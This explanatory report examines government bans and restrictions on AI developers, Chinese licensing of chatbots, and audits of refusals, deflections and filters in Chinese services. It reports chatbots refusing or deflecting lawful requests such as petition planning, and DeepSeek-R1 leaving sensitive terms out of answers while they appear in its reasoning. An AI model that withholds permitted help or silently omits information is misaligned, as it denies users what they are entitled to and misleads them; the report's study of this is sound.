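# How national bans on AI developers affect which model values people encounter

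## Where a chatbot's political behaviour comes from

Governments have begun to decide which AI chatbots their populations can use. Some block a foreign company's service or forbid officials to install it, some fund domestic companies, and China blocks foreign chatbots and licenses domestic ones. A developer ban, in the broad sense, is any government measure that stops or limits the use of a named developer's models. People ask chatbots about politics and use them to write political texts, so a government that chooses among developers may also be choosing, deliberately or not, what answers its population gets.

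Chatbots may differ in whether they will help plan a lawful petition, including recruiting neighbours to sign, setting up tables and answering questions. Even the same chatbot can respond differently depending on where the petition takes place. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handled a request of this kind. When the request concerned Canada, Kimi offered "a practical framework" for the campaign. When the researchers changed the location to Chinese cities but kept the activity the same, Kimi gave no plan and pointed to officially approved channels.

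### Four places where politics can enter

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it is given. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A chatbot's political behaviour can come from the model or from the rest of the system.

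Developers collect training text from across the internet, remove duplicates and material they consider harmful, and then begin pre-training. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A procedure then adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A model can pick up a political slant from this process without anyone writing a political rule. If most of the Chinese-language text about an event comes from state newspapers, the most likely continuation of a question about that event will resemble a state newspaper. The developer's choice of which documents to remove can strengthen or weaken that tendency.

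Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the procedure pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Not every developer uses both methods. According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses no reinforcement learning. Whatever the method, somebody decides what a good reply looks like. If a guideline ranked "contact the relevant authority" above a campaign plan, a model trained on it would learn to answer petition requests much as Kimi did. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which is why Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects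 the idea that it adds a removable safety layer to a neutral core.

The company that runs a chatbot may not have built the model, and it adds its own instructions, usually through a system prompt. This is text that the service places before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. For example, a bank can tell its customer-service bot not to discuss politics. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Web search also affects a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot relies on pages that a search engine selected.

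A service filter is software around a model that blocks questions or answers without changing the model's weights. The user may see a stock apology or only an error message. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on the status of Taiwan, reports that the service for Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, returned an error code on sensitive prompts. The paper interprets the code as a sign that a filter stopped the question before it reached the model.

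Training text and post-training shape a model's weights, whereas system prompts and filters belong to the service that runs it. This difference matters for bans because many developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run or retrain. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a release. Someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a computer in Berlin avoids the company's filter but keeps whatever training put into the weights, at least until somebody retrains them. A network block on the company's own app would cut people off from the filtered service but would not affect downloaded copies.

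### Model values, and three ways to fall short of an answer

Model values are the patterns in what a model refuses, recommends, and presents as true or disputed on political and moral questions. A model can have values in this sense without having beliefs or intentions. The term also excludes what a developer wants its models to do, because models can behave differently. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports both progress in getting models to follow the company's rules and "significant room for improvement".

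A chatbot's political behaviour shows in regularities across many replies, because a model produces probabilities and each reply is one draw from them. A single refusal may be a fluke, so auditors repeat their questions. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, put every prompt to every model five times for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

A refusal is an explicit statement by a model or its service that it will not answer or help. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has a stock refusal: "I cannot provide an answer to this question."

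A chatbot deflects when it withholds the requested help without saying so. When asked about the Chinese petition, for example, Kimi wrote about citizens' right to express opinions "in accordance with the law" but did not plan the petition.

Framing is which side a model takes, what it emphasises and what it leaves out when it does answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes omission in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sensitive terms appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. A reader who sees only the answer and does not already know the subject cannot tell that anything is missing.

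These categories overlap. *R1dacted* (2025), another study of DeepSeek's models, has a category for template-like replies that present China favourably without answering the question. Such replies both deflect the question and frame the topic. Auditors also define refusal differently. Liu and colleagues count a reply that only points to official channels as a refusal, but not a hedged reply that gives part of the help. A second, broader count of failures includes both. The Oversight Board asked some questions that demanded a yes or a no, and counted an even-handed survey of both sides as a refusal. It also counted a satirical limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism of its target. Two audits can therefore report different refusal rates for identical replies.

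### What an audit can trace

An audit records a model's answers to questions. If a chatbot refuses a request for help with a petition, its training text may have held little besides official language on the subject, or human raters may have marked down campaign plans. The system prompt may forbid political organising, or a filter may have caught the word "petition" before the request reached the model. Any of these causes can produce the same refusal. *The Neutral Mask* makes the general point that observing bias in output does not reveal how or why it arises. Asking the chatbot for its reasons does not solve this, because models' explanations of their own output are unreliable, as the Oversight Board warns.

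Researchers can narrow down the source of a chatbot's behaviour by holding some stages fixed. If a model's weights are open, they can run it on their own computer and compare it with the company's online service. If the versions and settings match, a difference points to the system prompt, the filter or other software in the service. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. The Oversight Board took a partial step by switching off the cloud hosts' optional filters and giving every model the same short system prompt. This tests the model more directly, but under conditions less like those of the chatbot people use on their phones.

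To separate the effects of training text and post-training, *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven open-weight models that their developers released both as a base model and as a finished chat model. Both versions were given the same short conflict scenarios and asked which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down another country's aircraft that has entered its airspace. The score is log P(A) − log P(B), where P is the probability the model gives to each letter, averaged over both orders of the countries to cancel out any tendency to pick the first letter. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Subtracting the base model's score from the chat model's gives the shift that appeared with post-training. The test was repeated in English, French and Chinese to measure how much the language of the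 prompt matters.

The two researchers acknowledge that the subtraction may miss a leaning in the base model if a forced choice between two letters fails to reveal it. A released "base" model may also have been trained on some instruction-style data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) instead compares the political stances in training texts with those in models' answers. This requires developers to publish their data, and the paper could follow the full sequence of training stages in only one model family, OLMo 3. A match between texts and answers is also only a correlation, and data from a later stage may lean the same way.

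A researcher who identified the stage behind a behaviour would still not know its cause. A law, commercial caution or the opinions of staff can act through any of the four stages, by shaping which documents a company keeps, what its raters reward, what its system prompt forbids or what its filter blocks.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that developer bans change the political behaviour people meet in chatbots, and do so according to the developer's nationality, rests on four premises:

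1. Bans change which models people use.
2. Those models differ in their values.
3. The difference follows the developer's country.
4. The difference reaches people's actual questions and beliefs.

Researchers can test whether bans change which models people choose by comparing surveys, web traffic and app downloads from before and after a ban, preferably alongside the same data from a similar country that imposed none. The comparison can mislead because people get round network blocks, and a banned developer's open weights may be used in a product with another name. The developer may also have geo-blocked the country, refusing to serve users there, before the government acted, in which case the ban took away little access.

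Audits are the right way to measure differences in values between models, provided that every model gets the same questions in the same language at about the same time, and that auditors code all the replies by the same rules.

Tying the difference to the developer's country is harder. An audit cannot separate nationality from language if it tests Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English. Small samples also limit the evidence. Liu and colleagues' main comparison by country uses four Chinese and four American models, so there are 70 ways to assign the country labels. If the labels meant nothing, the real assignment would still produce the largest gap about once in 70 tries, or 1.4% of the time. Even a perfect split between the countries could not give stronger statistical evidence than that. A country label also combines the effects of regulation with those of training data,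 model design and the habits of particular firms. Better evidence would come from comparing one company's models before and after a change in the law, or versions of one model that a company prepared for two markets.

If the third premise were false, a ban could still change which model values people encounter, since it would replace one set of models with another. But the government could not predict the direction of the change from the developer's nationality.

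The last premise concerns exposure, the share of a population's questions that receive a given kind of answer. Let u be the share of all questions that go to a model, and r the share of those questions that the model refuses. Exposure to refusals is the sum of u × r over all the models in use. A ban changes u. Audits estimate r, usually with questions the auditors wrote themselves, so only records of real conversations can show how often people ask such questions.

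In a hypothetical country where 2% of chatbot questions are political, a ban moves 40% of all questions from a model that refuses 5% of political requests to one that refuses 45%. The country's refusal rate for political requests rises by 16 percentage points, but the extra refusals make up about three in a thousand of all questions (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.02). Most users would never notice the change, but it would matter to someone organising a petition.

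Finding out whether chatbots change people's beliefs requires another kind of evidence, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots for some weeks and then measures their opinions. People have less reason to look elsewhere after a slanted answer than after a refusal.

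## What counts as a ban on an AI developer

A government measure counts as a ban on an AI developer if it limits the use of a named developer's models. News reports use the word "ban" for measures of very different reach. In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices, but Australians could still use its app on their own phones. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and people there could no longer open it without a workaround. Both measures were developer bans, but only Indonesia's could have changed much about the answers a whole population gets.

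### Who loses access

| Measure | Example | Who loses access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | Indonesia against Grok, January 2026 | Everyone in the country, except people who get round the block | Sexual images of real people, made without their consent |
| App-store removal | South Korea against DeepSeek, February 2025 | People who had not yet installed the app | Data protection |
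| Ban on government devices | Australia against DeepSeek, February 2025 | Federal officials at work | Security |
| Procurement exclusion | The Pentagon against Anthropic's Claude, 2026 | The department and contractors on its projects | The developer's influence over its own model |
| Geo-block | Anthropic against China, September 2025 | Users in China, and companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership | Legal and security risks |
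| Export limit by the home government | The United States on Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | Foreign users and, in practice, many Americans | Hacking capabilities |

In a network block, a regulator orders internet providers to stop carrying traffic to a service. Users can often get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. An app-store removal requires only Apple and Google to cooperate, and it leaves installed copies and the website working unless the authority acts against those too. Under a procurement exclusion, a government can refuse to buy anything that contains the developer's model, including software that another company sells.

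A geo-block is the developer's own decision and therefore not a ban.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within four weeks, seven of the authorities listed below had acted against the company.

| Place | Date | Measure | Main stated reason | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection | None set |
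| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ban for government agencies and critical infrastructure | Security; the cabinet also raised censorship | None set |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Ban on state devices | Data harvesting | None set |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Ban on federal systems and devices | Security | None set |
| New York | 10 February 2025 | Ban on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship | None set |
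| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Ban on state devices and networks | Security | None set |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Data protection | 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin regulator's notice to Apple and Google | Data transfers to China | Not applicable |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Ban in state administration | Security | None set |
| US federal civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Procurement exclusion and removal | Security and data | None set |

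Italy's data protection authority, which had suspended ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

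In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the data protection regulator's request. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies abroad without consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed after ten weeks. The regulator's demands concerned data handling, so they gave DeepSeek no reason to change the chatbot's political answers.

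The German case barely counts as a ban. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The companies had to review the notice, but they could decide whether to remove the apps.

The Czech cybersecurity agency argued that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the state, so the state could access users' data. Australia also cited security. Taiwan's cabinet mentioned possible censorship in DeepSeek's answers as well as the risk of data going to China. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited DeepSeek's links to foreign government "surveillance and censorship". The statements from Taiwan and New York come closest to an objection to the model's values, but both governments restricted DeepSeek only in the public sector.

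American states also differed in whose access they restricted. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes an executive order that covers employees on state devices, contractors on state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. Under that last rule, a visitor with a private phone loses access only while connected to the state's network. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would extend device bans to other Chinese models.

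The federal government acted against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a council of agencies review a supplier and recommend that the government exclude it. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The DHS order against DeepSeek dates from 24 July 2026, but DHS published it only in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. They can apply for exceptions, for example if removal would harm a mission-critical function.

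Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the risks that DHS listed, which include servers in China, the Chinese state's access to company infrastructure, tracking of users and possible malware in the models. None of the listed risks concerns the political content of the models' answers. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "the overstretching of the concept of national security".

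Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not cover private computers or personal use. It affects only what federal civilian employees use at work, and they number roughly two million, well under 1% of the US population. Even if all of them had relied on DeepSeek, the direct effect on the country's exposure to its answers would have been small.

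Officials may have been concerned about censorship even though they gave other reasons for the bans. A data protection authority has legal power over personal data but not over political slant, so it will cite data protection whatever else its staff think of the chatbot. The legal ground still determines what a developer must fix to get a ban lifted. DeepSeek could satisfy the South Korean regulator with a new privacy policy, whereas a government that objected to its answers would have had to ask for a different model or filter.

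### Blocks prompted by a chatbot's output

In July 2025, Grok answered Turkish users on the social network X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and a court in Ankara ordered a block on about fifty of Grok's posts. People in Turkey could still use the chatbot, although many headlines said the country had banned it. The order was content removal, not a developer ban, because it limited what people could read without limiting their use of the model.

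Indonesia's and Malaysia's temporary blocks on Grok in January 2026 were developer bans because they stopped the use of a named company's model. Around the new year, users were getting Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. In mid-January, under pressure from several governments, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

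These blocks could change how a chatbot behaved even for people who didn't switch to another one. The lasting change was in what Grok refuses, and X applied the new restriction to users everywhere. A temporary ban can therefore affect model values in countries that never imposed one, if the developer wants the market back and changes its product for everyone.

### Limits from the developer's side of the border

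OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese programmers could use its models through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block that traffic. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, already restricted access by location, and in September 2025 it also began to restrict access by ownership. A company anywhere in the world now loses access if owners from an unsupported country such as China hold more than half of it. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the state's military and intelligence services.

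China blocks foreign chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately block users in China. If either side lifted its block, the other's would still restrict access to ChatGPT and Claude. Comparing chatbot use in China with use elsewhere therefore cannot isolate the effect of the Chinese ban.

Home governments can also restrict what their companies supply abroad. In early June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities. It had removed them by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Controls aimed at foreign users can also limit choice at home. TechCentral.ie (2026), citing CNBC, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had to stop for two weeks and could then release its Mythos 5 model only to certain federal agencies and companies, while its Fable 5 model was still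 unavailable. Critics argued that the controls gave Chinese competitors an opening.

In an August letter, US senators asked the administration which legal powers it would use for such restrictions, and whether export controls could restrict foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Such controls would cut people off by nationality, even where their neighbours kept access.

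On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says the commerce ministry was reportedly leading the talks, and suggests that Beijing wanted controls on dangerous models similar to the controls Washington was building. The officials also discussed open-source models, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*.

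China's draft export controls, proposed on 16 October, cover 23 AI technologies and are narrower than the July reports had suggested. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they could restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters (model weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. Exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data would be illegal.

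People abroad could still use Chinese chatbots under China's draft AI export rules. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps. It also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The consultation was due to close on 15 November, with final rules to follow.

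The draft is not a developer ban because it sets a general rule and doesn't single out any company. It could still affect the answers foreigners get. If the final rules made it harder to run the largest Chinese models abroad but left the companies' own services open, some foreign users would switch from copies they control to the companies' services, which may filter answers.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

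The bans on DeepSeek rest largely on the fear that a foreign state can control the company or reach its data. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American developer, Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon then removed Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act that DHS later used against DeepSeek.

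On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer has some ability to influence its models, because it trains them and usually supplies the updates. Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing to drop limits on use.

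*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company argues that the majority's rule gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

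This exclusion counts as a developer ban because a government stopped part of its own workforce from using a named developer's models, although the public kept access to Claude. It also comes close to a ban over model values. The dispute was about contract terms rather than Claude's replies, but a company that prohibits a use in its contracts may also train its model to refuse that use. Excluding suppliers over such terms also gives other developers a reason to relax theirs.

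The case is unfinished because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, treated that request as still open on 20 November and expected the court to grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in a separate case in August, finding that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

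### American proposals on companies' use of Chinese models

The largest potential change in the United States concerns private companies, many of which have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and good. In July 2026, Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* relayed a State Department spokesperson's objection that these models "censor dissent and reflect CCP [Chinese Communist Party] ideology and values". This objection is about the models' values, which are not among the risks listed in the DHS order.

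Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several earlier plans, from 2025, to restrict Chinese AI. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of agencies approved listing the firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

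A restriction on private use could also raise free-speech issues under the First Amendment, according to CNBC coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). Even so, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CNBC that he expected the executive branch and Congress to make their disapproval known to companies.

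Events since then have largely followed Remler's prediction. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026) summarises a 30 July letter in which Cotton urged the Commerce Department to counter American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. In August the White House settled on a framework under which American developers can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework does not cover open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) calls the question of Chinese open models "far from resolved". The DHS order, which became public in October, does not bind private firms, but experts in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence software companies and cloud providers. A supplier to both federal agencies and private customers may find it simpler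 to remove DeepSeek from everything it sells.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy, which found that companies already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", it recommends ways to find out where the models are in use. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the technology without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A disclosure rule would not be a developer ban, because every model would remain legal to use, but a company that has to tell its customers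 about a Chinese model may decide to replace it.

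## China: foreign chatbots blocked, domestic ones licensed

China goes much further than the American proposals. It blocks foreign chatbots and requires domestic ones to undergo a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before companies can offer them to the public. Someone in Shanghai who wants help with a political text therefore usually chooses among chatbots whose developers have all accepted the same content rules.

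### The block and the grey market around it

The Great Firewall is a set of network filters that China has run since the late 1990s. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues summarise two decades of research on how it works in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. When a browser looks up a forbidden site, the filters can return a false address. They can also read the site name that a browser sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, and they detect and block many tools for getting round them. Wikipedia and *The New York Times* are among the sites that people in mainland China cannot open.

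OpenAI and Anthropic add a second barrier by blocking access from China. In July 2026 Anthropic stepped up its detection of unauthorised users after reports that the Chinese companies Ant Group and ByteDance were reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

Many Chinese programmers get past both barriers by paying a relay service, which forwards their requests to many developers' APIs, accepts Chinese payment methods and often charges less than the official price. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, or 国家安全部 (2026), warned of four risks: relays may leak or sell customers' data, pass off a weak model as a better one, plant malicious code, or send data abroad without the required security assessment. The ministry did not list the political content of foreign models'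 answers as a risk, and it credited relays with filling a gap in the market. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms and protect user data. Western governments gave much the same reasons for restricting DeepSeek.

People in the trade disagree about whether a relay is illegal in itself. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), quotes an anonymous operator who thinks only certain methods are illegal, such as registering accounts in bulk or using stolen credit card details. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, takes a stricter view. A company that resells Chinese models can comply by getting an internet licence and signing agency agreements with the developers, but Claude and GPT have no lawful agents in mainland China, so Shao sees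 no fully compliant way to sell them there. Shao adds that getting round a foreign platform's access controls may count as breaking into a computer system. On that reading, Chinese criminal law helps enforce the American companies' geo-blocks, and an operator with more than 10,000 users and a monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison.

In May 2026 the operator of a Shanghai relay announced that it was closing. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he expected to be convicted. In early August several relays stopped or reduced their connections to GPT and Claude, according to *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026), a report in the Chinese edition of The Epoch Times (大纪元). It describes screenshots of a group chat in which one operator says that police in Hangzhou summoned and disciplined him, and set a deadline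 for removing platforms without the right licences. The Epoch Times has long opposed the Chinese Communist Party, and screenshots of an unnamed person's messages are weak evidence of an official order. But the account is consistent with what another operator told China Newsweek in June, that suppliers had begun to turn away resellers without an internet licence.

The pressure probably closed many grey-market relays, but some would have disappeared anyway because relays are short-lived. *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an August article on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), cites a rough estimate from people in the business that 60–70% of the relays findable online had vanished within three months of the first signals in May. The same article mentions a security team that revisited a group of relays after half a year and found more than 70% of their domains dead. At a steady rate, a 70% loss in six months means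 about 45% in three, so ordinary turnover could explain much of the decline.

IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported on 5 October that resale of Claude in China had expanded rapidly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

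Relays probably do little to change the political answers that people in China get. Jiang reports that developers turn to American models for their stronger coding abilities, and coding requests rarely touch on politics. Customers also cannot be sure which model they are using. Hanzhi Liu, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 relays with colleagues. Liu told China Newsweek that some claimed to offer an official model but returned data in a format that did not match the developer's own interface. Someone who pays for Claude to avoid Chinese content rules could be getting answers from a cheap Chinese model.

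### What the state asks of a domestic chatbot

Domestic chatbots come under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC issued in 2023. The Measures require services to "uphold core socialist values" (the Communist Party's official set of national and civic values) and prohibit content that "subverts state authority" or threatens national security. Nancy Yu explains in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that developers must also go through a security evaluation and register their algorithms with the CAC before a public release.

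Earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, already required companies to label it and file their algorithms with the CAC. Ablove and colleagues note that these filings must also describe a company's security monitoring and emergency plans.

This wording leaves companies to decide much of what their chatbots may say. A ban on subverting state authority does not specify whether a chatbot may name the country's leader, and some Chinese services block answers that do. A chatbot is also harder to control than a website, where an editor can delete a forbidden article once. A model writes new text for every user and may produce a forbidden sentence in reply to an innocent question. Developers cannot solve this by cleaning the training text, because there is too much to check and a model can make up an objectionable claim that was in none of its sources.

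The authorities can stop a company from offering its service if it skips the procedure. In July 2023 they reportedly ordered at least two sites to stop offering generative AI because the sites had not met the legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba received approval and released their first public chatbots that August.

The number of approvals then grew quickly. In early 2024, Yu counted 40 approved models and applications, 14 of them approved in January. Ablove and colleagues report 188 approved providers for 2024, with more than 600 million users in mainland China. The two counts use different units, but the growth suggests that licensing affects how Chinese chatbots behave more than how many there are.

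Many Chinese services also ask for a phone number, often a mainland one, and those numbers are tied to the owner's identity card. A user who knows this may decide not to ask a risky question, and an audit of the chatbot's answers would not detect that self-censorship.

### Where five services stop an answer

The duties in the Interim Measures apply to services, so a company can try to meet them by training its model, filtering inputs and outputs, or both. Ablove and colleagues studied the filters in March 2025 by testing the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen with web search switched on. They presented their results at a security conference in February 2026.

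Three experts on Chinese information controls helped choose 80 questions that might trigger censorship. The researchers wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 versions, and asked each service every version five times. A program typed the questions into each service's website at a human pace, started a new chat each time and recorded what appeared on the screen. The researchers also decrypted and saved the traffic between the browser and the company's server.

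By comparing what the server sent with what the user saw, researchers could tell whether a filter had removed an answer or the model had refused to give one. For example, when they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but a filter removed it and the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

In the table, a question counts as blocked if the service stopped it at least once in five tries. The last column shows the stage where most of a service's blocks occurred and the share that occurred there.

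| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

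An input filter checks the question before the service starts a search or an answer. When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at this stage, it did so on all five tries. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the massacre.

Services can also block a response at the web search stage. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before returning any results, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after the results arrived but before starting an answer. Search brings in text that the company did not choose for training. The researchers listed the ten sites that each service returned most often, and the Great Firewall blocks seven of the 33 different sites on those lists. A chatbot can therefore draw on pages that its users in mainland China could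 not open, unless a filter blocks the response. When their searches returned Wikipedia pages, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 answers and Qwen blocked 34 of 373.

DeepSeek answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped the search, excluding questions blocked at input. The retrieved pages may have led the model to write sentences that the filter caught. But DeepSeek searched only about 15% of the time, and it may have searched mainly for questions about recent politics, which are more likely to be blocked even without a search.

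An output filter checks the answer while the model is producing it, so a user may see the first lines appear and then be replaced by an error message. Output blocks were much less consistent than input blocks. Of the 349 questions blocked at output, only 29 were blocked on all five tries, because the model words its answer differently each time. The most consistent blocks came from questions whose answers would normally contain a sensitive term. "Who is the leader of China?" is a harmless question, but a correct reply includes Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek's filter blocked the reply on at least four of five tries in every language.

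Switching language changed the total by at most eight questions out of 80, while switching service changed it by as many as 60. But language did affect which questions were stopped. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen each blocked one set of questions at input in both forms of Chinese and a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed territory when asked in English, but usually answered the same two in Chinese.

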